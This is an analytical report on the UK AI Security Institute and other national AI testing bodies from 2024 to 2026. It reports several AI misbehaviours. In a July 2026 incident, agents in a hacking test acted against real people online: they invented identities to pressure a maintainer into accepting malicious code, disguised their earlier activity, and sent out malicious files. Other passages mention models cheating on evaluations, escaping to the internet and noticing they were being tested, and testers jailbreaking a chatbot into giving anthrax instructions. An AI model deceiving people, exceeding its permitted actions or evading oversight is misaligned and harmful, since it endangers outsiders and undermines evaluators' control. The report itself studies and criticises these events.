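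The institute published the Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025, four days before Beaumont's review. Institute staff combined results from models released between 2022 and October 2025. They generally gave each model ten attempts at each task, then averaged its success rates across tasks. Many of the charts show the best score by any model up to each date. Such a line can never go down, so it is a good guide to what the most capable model can do but not to how typical models perform.

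These are some of the main results:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes for one model | Over 7 hours for another |

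The institute's summary gives the starting point for apprentice-level hacking as just over 10% in early 2024, which is consistent with under 9% a few months earlier. The definition of an apprentice varies between someone with less than a year's experience and someone with one to three years.

The 50% is also more impressive than it looks next to the 36% of apprentice tasks that the upgraded Claude passed in the joint reports of 2024. In those tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The Trends Report uses the average success rate, which is harder to raise.

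Improvements in the testers' software complicate comparisons over time. In one experiment, staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave a single model, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. If the AI Security Institute tested newer models with better software and did not retest the older ones, some of the measured progress came from the software. The institute thought its tests were more likely to understate what today's models can do, because it often couldn't retrain them or let them use as much computing power as a determined attacker might.

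The self-replication result needs careful interpretation too, because the tasks test separate skills, such as buying computing power or getting through a bank's identity checks, and models were still weak at the later stages. The institute also searched 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed without being told to. It found none, although a few models had noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

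The AI Security Institute tried to jailbreak two unnamed "leading systems" released six months apart. Testers broke the first with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. The institute did not say whether the same company made both, so the comparison may not show progress in a single product. Some of the difference may come from one company being more careful than the other.

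The institute acknowledged this unevenness, reporting that basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems and that progress had been much more limited outside biology. It attributed the strongest safeguards to the companies' effort, including new training methods and additional filters. Its own testing may have contributed to that effort, but a comparison of two anonymous models can't show how much.

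### A doubling time that lasted two months

The institute's researchers estimated how long hacking tasks would take a human expert, then worked out the length of task that models could complete half the time. That length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A doubling time of eight months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8. In February 2026 the institute revised its estimate to 4.7 months, which gives about 5.9.

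The difference builds up quickly. If models can manage one-hour tasks today, an eight-month doubling time would bring them to 2.8-hour tasks in a year and eight-hour tasks in two. A doubling time of 4.7 months would bring them to 5.9 hours in a year and about 34 hours in two. A minister who relied on the December figure would expect models to handle a day's work in two years, rather than the most of a week's work implied by the February figure.

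In May 2026 the institute said that two newer models had exceeded both trends. Two models are too few to establish a third trend, but the December estimate had clearly proved too slow within five months of publication.

In the body of the report, the AI Security Institute called eight months an "estimated upper bound", meaning the true doubling time might be shorter. It also wrote that readers should not treat the report as a forecast. But the summary, which far more people will have read, gives the eight-month figure without describing it as an upper bound. The summary also describes "performance in some areas" as doubling, which is easy to misread as the models' success rate doubling, when it was the length of the tasks that doubled.

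A claim about the speed of AI progress should therefore be given with both its publication date and the date of the newest model behind it. The newest models behind this estimate were already two months old when the report came out. The estimate was a reasonable summary of older data, and the institute deserves credit for revising it in public.

The revisions also help with the institute's original mission to "minimise surprise". There had been no record of what officials expected, and a published trend line comes close to being one. When two models exceeded the trend, outsiders could see that AI had advanced faster than the institute's own data had suggested, and roughly by how much.

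### What Beaumont left out

The 2025 review gives no budget or headcount. Beaumont wrote that the team had grown, and in its research agenda the UK AI Security Institute called itself the largest government team of its kind, but neither gave a number. Without those figures, readers cannot judge whether 30 models in two years is a lot.

Beaumont did not list any missed aims either. He did not mention the specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities that the institute's leaders had promised in November 2024 to help define, or the promised law that would have put the institute on a statutory footing.

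The research agenda would have made a good checklist for judging the institute's progress. In May the institute planned to build simulated networks on which to test hacking agents, and by December it had published results from one. It also expected to run studies comparing how well less-skilled people complete hacking tasks with AI and with only the internet, but neither the Trends Report nor the review gives a result from such a study.

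The most surprising omission is the criminal misuse team, the main addition when Kyle changed the name. Ministers presented the team in February as a central part of the new institute, but ten months later the public had no account of what it had done. None of the ten achievements mentions its work, and crime is not among the six areas of testing in the Trends Report. The team may have spent the year on research too sensitive to publish, or it may have been slow to start.

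## 2024 to 2026: reports from other countries and the international network

In March 2026 Japan's AI safety institute (J-AISI) published its headcount and a list of its own problems. Adam Beaumont had included neither in his British review three months earlier. Accounts from other countries are less complete. Most of these institutes write guidance, fund research or support companies, so the number of models they have tested is a poor measure of their work. They also ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The testers learned a good deal about how to run tests, but it is much less clear whether the exercises changed anything outside the institutes.

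### Japan's annual report

J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) covers the fiscal year that ended on 31 March 2026. J-AISI studies how to evaluate AI, helps write standards, and brings together industry, universities and foreign institutes. It is part of a government agency for information technology and takes direction from the Cabinet Office and a dozen ministries and agencies.

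Nearly all of J-AISI's claims are about outputs. It released free testing software in September 2025, a book on responding to AI incidents in January 2026, and manuals for companies appointing a chief AI officer in March. About ten companies gave feedback on the software, and more than 30 organisations joined working groups on subjects such as robotics and healthcare. J-AISI did not report how many companies use the software or whether any of them found a flaw by using it.

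The list also makes the year look busier than it was, because four of the nine items under evaluation methods and guides came out in March 2025, before the fiscal year began. J-AISI gave the dates, so readers can correct for this. One of the four, a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, led to a more detailed academic paper in June.

J-AISI was frank about its limits. It had about 30 staff, including part-timers, and struggled to recruit because AI specialists were scarce and civil service rules restricted what it could offer them. Its many partner organisations had different rules for handling information, which made it hard to respond quickly. It planned to "start building" an environment for independent testing of AI, which suggests it could not yet do the kind of testing the British institute does.

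Admitting a staff shortage can also help an institute get more staff. The Japanese cabinet had already decided in December 2025 to roughly double J-AISI's workforce. Even so, these admissions are useful to anyone judging the institute, and the British reviews contain few like them.

J-AISI compared itself with three larger bodies, putting the UK institute at about 200 staff and the American centre (CAISI) and the EU AI Office at about 60 each. It gave no source for these figures. The UK and American figures fit Transformer's estimate that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

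This was J-AISI's second annual report. In the first, J-AISI had listed similar work, including a Japanese translation of NIST's guidance on managing AI risks.

### Grants in Canada and company support in South Korea

The web page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* gives the institute's goal as advancing the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks. The institute shares the initials CAISI with the American centre. Much of its research runs through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that received C$27 million from the government for an independent programme.

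*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) summarised CIFAR's review of the programme's first year. CIFAR committed C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, about 9% of the award and an average of C$200,000 per project. Davidson called the projects "groundbreaking", but most were too new to judge. The programme's directors went further and said the review showed that Canada had the expertise to "move the needle" on the hardest problems in AI safety. A list of grants can show only that Canada has researchers who want to work on those problems.

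The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists the expected outcomes of the funding, including giving policymakers useful knowledge about AI safety and keeping highly qualified people in the field. Davidson gave no example of a policymaker using the research.

CIFAR's review covers only the research programme. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers facing questions in Parliament, claims that the institute as a whole had "initiated work" in all three of its priority areas for 2025–26. Starting one project in each area would be enough to make that claim true.

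South Korea opened its institute in November 2024. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes the institute as evaluating AI risks, researching ways to reduce them, and helping Korean companies compete and expand abroad. The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, also presented it as a partner for those companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*.

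Two months later, Kim gave an interview to the same newspaper. Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director* reported that the institute would not disclose its evaluation results externally. An institute that wants to help companies compete has a reason to keep their bad results private. But if it also publishes no review of its own work, the public has almost nothing to judge it by.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) provide an outside check on some of these bodies by recording what each of the international network's ten members did in the three joint tests. They relied on published documents, many written by the institutes themselves, so they could spot gaps in the record more easily than false statements.

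| Body | Main work | Its account of itself | What Adan and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Guides, standards, testing software | Annual reports | Ran models in at least one joint test |
| Canada | Research and grants | Review of the CIFAR programme | No record of running models |
| South Korea | Evaluation, research, company support | No annual review found | Ran tests in the third exercise |
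| Singapore | Testing methods and software | Reports on joint tests | Led exercises and ran the models |
| EU AI Office | Applying EU law on AI, as well as testing | Shared reports on joint tests | Ran tests in the third exercise |
| Australia | Testing and research | Web page on the second joint test | Ran its own tests in the second and third exercises |

The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says that Australia contributed to the second exercise, drawing on researchers at the national science agency. The outside study supports this.

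### Why the number of models tested can't rank them

The UK institute had tested over 30 models by December 2025, by its own count. J-AISI and the Canadian institute would rank near the bottom on that measure, but testing models was never their main work. If a Japanese hospital used J-AISI's free software to find a dangerous fault in its chatbot, J-AISI would have done some good without increasing the number of models it had tested.

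Grants make the count even harder to interpret. The projects in the Canadian review include a study of 11 leading AI models by the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto. The Canadian institute could perhaps claim to have "supported the evaluation of 11 models" without its own staff testing any of them.

Joint tests have the opposite problem, because several institutes can count the same model. Three institutes tested Llama 3.1 in November 2024, so a worldwide total could count that one model three times.

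Unlike the other bodies, the European Commission is also in charge of applying the EU's law on AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to meet standards of validity and reproducibility. If that leads a company to test its own model properly, the Commission's AI Office has had an effect without running the test. A fair comparison would therefore judge each body by its own task, for example by asking whether companies follow Japan's guides or whether Canadian officials use the research they paid for. None of these bodies has published much evidence of that kind.

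### One model, three scores

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They announced a joint statement on assessing risk, the results of a first shared test, and over $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*.

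| Published | Models | Tasks | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025, in full that June | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with Japan and the UK |
| July 2025 | Two models acting as agents, in the part on fraud and data leaks | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, UK |

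The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the first exercise as a trial of the process and acknowledged that some questions were probably too easy for current models. The American, British and Singaporean teams each tested the same model on the same public questions and met weekly to compare notes.

On the maths questions, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US team scored 96.4% and the UK team 94.8%, but Singapore's first result was 89.9%. The teams compared their code and read the model's answers, and found that the gap came from how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

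The reading test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. Nearly right answers earned partial credit. The US team scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. There was no mistake to fix this time, but the US team had spent longer improving its instructions and let the model reason before answering, while the other two had kept their instructions basic.

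So the testers' choices alone moved the score by more than nine points. That is large compared with many of the differences between models that the institutes have reported. In the joint British and American tests published the same month, for example, Claude led its nearest rival on UK software tasks by two points. Scores from different institutes can't safely be compared unless the institutes used the same method.

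The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it examples of reasoning only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Ten languages and a machine judge

The second exercise tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English for the tests. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, but some languages had only part of it.

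Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then people who knew the language checked its verdicts. Where they disagreed, the human verdict counted. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems to see whether the setup affected the results.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results for both models. The gap appeared in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with little training data. Of the five areas, protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property.

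The human checkers found problems that would not show up in a single score. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, a model might warn the user that a request was harmful but still give part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which the testers attributed to politeness. An AI judge that looks for a clear "no" could easily misread both kinds of answer. Vij and colleagues concluded that AI judges were promising but still needed human oversight.

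The exercise's reported results came from only one run per language, most languages had few checkers, and some translated prompts still contained English names or references to Japanese celebrities. Vij and colleagues named the two models but did not say which results belonged to which, so a Kenyan bank choosing between them would learn that Kiswahili safeguards need checking but could not tell which model to avoid.

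### Who gets to run the tests

The third exercise moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on hacking, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). As in the earlier exercises, the testers cared more about the method than the scores. The United States did not take part.

Kenya's role had grown by then. In the second exercise, its staff checked and analysed the Kiswahili responses. In the third, they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and scored them with its own tools.

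Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test is different from having the power to choose what is tested, run the test and repeat it. Kenya helped decide what the agents would face, but as far as the public record shows, it could not rerun its own tasks when a new model came out. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. They also cite a 2024 study by Araujo, Fort and Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to support the point that the first institutes concentrated lasting testing capacity in a few rich countries.

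National wealth doesn't fully explain who ran the models. Canada is rich, but its role was close to Kenya's. Canada translated prompts, checked answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Adan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether either country wanted a larger role.

There is also a good argument for having one team run all the tests. In the first exercise, three expert teams got three different scores for the same model because of small differences in software. If Singapore tests all the languages on one system, a gap between Kiswahili and English is more likely to be real. However, the other members get less practice at running tests.

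The scoring results make that drawback look more serious. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring tools, so the people best placed to notice the errors had the least say over the tools. As Adan and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the division of labour caused the errors.

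### A new name and two leaders

At their fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Ministers and officials now presented testing largely as a way to build trust so that more people would use AI.

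The UK became the network's coordinator at the same time. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in the government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain and its partners would "lead from the front".

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), by contrast, describes CAISI as the network's founder and the host of the San Diego meeting, and does not mention a British coordinator. CAISI did not exist under that name when the network began, but its predecessor played a leading part. NIST also wrote that CAISI would use the network to promote American interests and values and to "counter authoritarian influence".

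Both governments have some evidence on their side. The US was the first chair and hosted two of the first four meetings. The UK helped to lead all three exercises, though its share of the second is uncertain. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the short report on the second exercise, names Singapore, Japan and the UK as lead authors. In the full report, Vij and colleagues credit Singapore alone with leading it. Judging by who did the work, Singapore has at least as good a claim as the UK to have led the network's testing.

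Britain's record as coordinator is easier to judge. In February 2026 it promised to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance later that year, and the guidance was ready by July. But Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, so under British coordination the network has produced advice on testing and, as far as the public can see, no new tests. The UK and US did test Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but without the other members.

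### What the members agreed on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement from the San Diego talks. Some are elementary, such as that testers should know why they are running a test. The more demanding points include describing methods well enough for others to repeat the work, reporting how uncertain the results are, and considering different languages and cultures.

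Several members were not following the paper's point about openness. The UK institute had left some models unnamed in its Trends Report, published two months before the paper. The director of Korea's institute had planned to keep results private. In June 2026, four months after the paper came out, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The consensus among officials was voluntary and could do little about such decisions.

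The members left five questions open:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause real harm
- what to test first when money and time are short
- how much information to share
- how flexible a standard report form should be
- how to test a whole AI product, as opposed to the model inside it.

By their Seoul meeting in July 2026, members had published papers on three of these, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole products. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a model's safeguards. France advised institutes with few resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

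If institutes published those answers, outsiders could later see whether a test had affected a decision. The organisers of the network's three exercises designed them to improve testing methods and treated the scores as secondary, so the exercises were not meant to inform any such decision.

The first guide from the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, is *Best Practice* (2026). It is for independent testers who want to run existing automated tests. Some of its advice matches the lessons of the joint exercises. It says testers should always mark answers in the same way, but may vary the instructions they give a model if they want to find the best it can do. It also says they should check an AI judge's verdicts against human ones. The exercises probably contributed to this advice, though the guide also builds on an American draft from NIST.

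The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, uplift studies or how to interpret results. The omitted tests include those that matter most for judging whether a model is dangerous. Automated question sets were a sensible place to start, since new testers are likely to use them first, and members plan to turn to agents next. But the network took 20 months from its first joint test to agree on guidance for the simplest kind of test.

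### Decisions that followed from shared work

Singapore's corrected maths score is the clearest case of an institute changing something because of shared results. Its staff might well have kept the lower score if they hadn't seen the American and British figures. The correction usefully improved a measurement but didn't affect anyone's safety.

Canada made a more important decision when it launched its institute in November 2024. It planned to use the International AI Safety Report as the "initial roadmap" for choosing its research priorities, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). Yoshua Bengio leads the report, which was then called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and the UK institute provides its secretariat.

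If CIFAR followed that plan, work supported by British officials affected how another country spent its research money. This is better evidence of influence than the number of authors or readers. But Bengio founded Mila, one of the three national AI institutes represented on the programme's research council, and CIFAR already funded his work. Canada would probably have listened to him even if someone else had provided the secretariat.

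The next edition came out in January 2025, with input from 96 researchers and officials (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*). At about the same time, the Canadian programme announced that it would fund year-long projects on problems such as identifying AI-generated content. That problem was also one of the network's first priorities, so it is hard to tell which influence mattered more.

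The UK institute has continued to promote the survey abroad. In May 2026 it organised a discussion of the latest edition with KDI, a Korean policy research institute, at an event hosted by the British embassy in Seoul, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). An event like this can inform officials about the findings, but attendance doesn't show that they used them.

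Shared work could also have produced risk thresholds to help enforce the promises that 16 AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The British government still lacked such thresholds two years later. The network's eight points of consensus do not include any thresholds, and its guide does not cover how to interpret results.

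## 2026: outside assessments of the UK institute and its own incident report

In 2026 journalists and policy researchers praised the UK's AI Security Institute for its staff, its access to unreleased models and the quality of its tests. Most also pointed out that it could not make companies act on its findings. By late November the institute had not published a general review of its year. Its most informative account of its own work was a report on a failure in one of its tests, in which AI agents targeted real people on the internet.

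### Six days to test Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. Anthropic may well have been right, but such a warning also generates publicity for the company that issues it. The UK institute was in a good position to check the claim. According to a New York Times profile reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, it was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. In 2024 the British and American institutes took four weeks after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to publish their results.

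Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The testers also gave it the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that they later used on Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

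Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least three successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The results on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on systems that control industrial equipment, were better evidence of progress. The April version never finished it, and the May version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

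The AI Security Institute was careful about what the April results showed. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, as in the later test of Kimi K3. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Its failure on Cooling Tower was also hard to interpret, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network before its skill with industrial equipment was tested.

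Readers drew different conclusions from the evaluation. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, thought it was still unclear whether the model was the fundamental threat that Anthropic claimed. The law firm Stephenson Harwood thought the evaluation supported a position between hype and dismissal and confirmed some of the substance of Anthropic's claims. Both readings are fair, because the testers had confirmed that the model was a large step up but not that it endangered a competent bank.

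In a review of the public evidence, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set out another argument made by sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The institute's results give this argument some support, since by early May GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of the institute's simulations. A tester with access to both companies' models is useful because each company has its own reasons for choosing particular tests.

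It is harder to show that anyone acted on the evaluation. The New York Times reported that security experts cited it widely, but named no company that changed its defences because of it. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was already giving this advice, so a company that followed it might have done so anyway. The published results also can't explain why Anthropic held the model back, because the company had announced that decision six days before they came out. The institute may have told the company more in private.

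The New York Times found more signs of influence on other governments. It reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models, similar in some ways to the British approach, and that Australia had opened its own institute after Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, visited officials there. But Australia had already joined the international network in 2024, so it may not have needed much persuading.

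### What outsiders praised, and how independent they were

By February 2026 The Economist had published an article headlined "Britain is the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector". The comparison is flattering, because the institute cannot order changes or enter without an invitation, as a factory inspector usually can.

The New York Times published the best account of the institute at work. In May it described how four testers got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but complied after a custom algorithm sent it thousands of automated prompts. The article was useful corroboration because the public had mostly relied on the institute and the AI companies for accounts of such attacks. But the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, and the article does not establish whether the instructions would have worked.

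The newspaper had no obvious stake in the institute, but most of the people it quoted did. Leung, Adam Beaumont, Ian Hogarth and Xander Davies all worked there, and Rishi Sunak had created it. The one outside expert, Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, had helped organise Leung's visit to Australia. The article also reported that many people feared the institute's work was not enough, but named none of them.

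In a report of 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute credited the UK institute with "world-class technical capacity", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). This praise carries more weight because the Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised the UK institute in 2024 for having no power to block a release. It still objected to that lack of power in 2026, describing the UK institute as dependent on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action, which left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. It wanted a separate regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they caused harm. The praise also helps its case for a regulator, which would be more credible if good testers already existed.

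The most favorable assessment is also the least independent. In August, CEPA, a think tank focused on relations between Europe and the United States, published an article in which Marta Granados Hernández concluded that London was the best place to review a dangerous model. She held a Google policy fellowship at CEPA, and the institute tests Google's models. Her main interviewee, Herbie Bradley, had helped set up the institute and was founding an AI company. CEPA disclosed all of these connections, and they do not make her conclusion wrong.

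But she made several errors, all of which make the institute's work sound more impressive. She wrote that its testers had warned in their evaluation that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, when they had said they could not tell whether the model would beat good defences. She also wrote that OpenAI had fixed every flaw the institute found in GPT-5 before release, which OpenAI did not claim. She praised the institute for publishing its methods and findings, although the New York Times had reported that it kept much of its research private.

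These accounts agree that the institute had attracted talented people, had unusual access to models and did good technical work. The accounts overlap, however, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. CEPA and the New York Times used nearly the same words to report that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, so one may have copied the other, or both may have relied on the institute. Neither article describes an attempt to repeat a test or audit the institute's records.

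The New York Times, CEPA and the Ada Lovelace Institute all noted that the UK institute could not compel anyone to act. The New York Times added that the institute's researchers did not receive information about how companies trained their best models, but the institute claims on its web page to have "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

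CEPA also thought the institute did not cover every threat, and pointed to specialists such as METR, which tests whether models can replicate on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour. This criticism is fairly weak, because the institute had published its own self-replication benchmark in 2025, and in April 2026 it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A clearer gap is bias, which ministers had removed from the institute's remit.

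### Was the access secure?

Some outsiders treated the institute's access to Mythos Preview as proof of its standing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy think tank, wrote in July that the institute was so trusted that it was the only body outside the US to receive early access. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that the institute received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law.

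That same week, researchers at Oxford told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. The day after their briefing, the Commons science committee warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to British testers first. Evidently, a company's trust in the institute does not guarantee early access if the company's own government wants otherwise.

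### Nineteen actions on the live internet

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour they stopped the tests and isolated the machines. They then discovered that AI agents trying to solve a simulated hacking challenge had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. About a week later the institute made this public in its *Incident Report* (2026) and a longer technical report.

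In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

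| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in about one run in five, more often than the institute's main figure of 10 in 122 runs suggests. The higher rate is still not a good estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left.

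The institute accepted much of the blame. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the companies' filters against hacking and given the agents open access to the internet, but it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. That mistake does not fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

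The institute had received some warnings. In April its own researchers reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed test environments) had identified the institute by name. On 21 July they reported finding cheating in all of their evaluations of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed the same day that its models had reached the internet during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The British incident began four days later, which left little time to redesign a test but enough to pause one.

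### What changed afterwards, and how outsiders responded

The AI Security Institute promised three changes. Staff would have to justify giving agents internet access each time, and would limit what the agents could reach. The institute would monitor tests as they ran and be able to block an agent that went beyond its permitted limits. Testers would also assume that a capable model might exceed its instructions, and would check that it could solve each task in the intended way. The institute began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and planned an independent review by METR.

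The AI Security Institute's later posts show that it followed up on at least some of this. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and on 23 October it examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. It had also begun to look for such behaviour deliberately, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute's list of posts still did not include a METR review on 25 November, though METR might publish one itself.

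The institute's report is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although the law firm Pinsent Masons said some commentators suspected that this incident and similar ones at AI companies were staged to show off powerful models. The institute described its own mistakes at length. It also wrote that it had worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to clean up after the agents and notify the users they had contacted. GitHub could easily have contradicted an invented story.

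Other responses were more serious. A news report in the Australian paper Country News treated the incident as a sign of lax safeguards in agent testing, at a time when companies were marketing agents as the future of business. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* pointed to gaps in how testers monitor and contain agents. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, began his post on the incident with "It happened again", because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the institute was supposed to check, had already disclosed accidents involving much the same mistake. Meta, another of those companies, disclosed a similar one on 6 August, according to eWeek.

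The institute's earlier reports counted the benefits of testing, but they never had to account for the risk that a tester creates when it switches off a model's protections. In this case, a volunteer's caution did more to prevent harm than any technical barrier.

### Reporting a failure instead of a success

The incident report is more useful to readers than Beaumont's list of ten achievements, which included no missed aims. It gives the number of runs with and without problems, names the two models responsible, and explains the institute's part in what happened. It also commits the institute to specific changes, so an MP could ask in a year whether live monitoring was in place.

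The incident report still contains some self-promotion. The institute called itself a capable organisation with strong safety practices, and wrote that this was precisely the kind of behaviour it existed to uncover. But the test was not designed to detect this behaviour, and general security monitoring caught it three days after it began.

The institute also had little choice about disclosure. GitHub and the project's maintainer already knew that something had happened, and OpenAI had set a precedent by disclosing its own incident. Outsiders would not know about a failure such as a test that missed a dangerous ability, so this one candid report is only weak evidence that the institute would disclose such a failure.

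### £66 million a year and a new director

On 22 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's web page listed funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million for grants, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing power. The computing figure is the value of national programmes that other researchers also use, so it should not be counted as part of the institute's budget.

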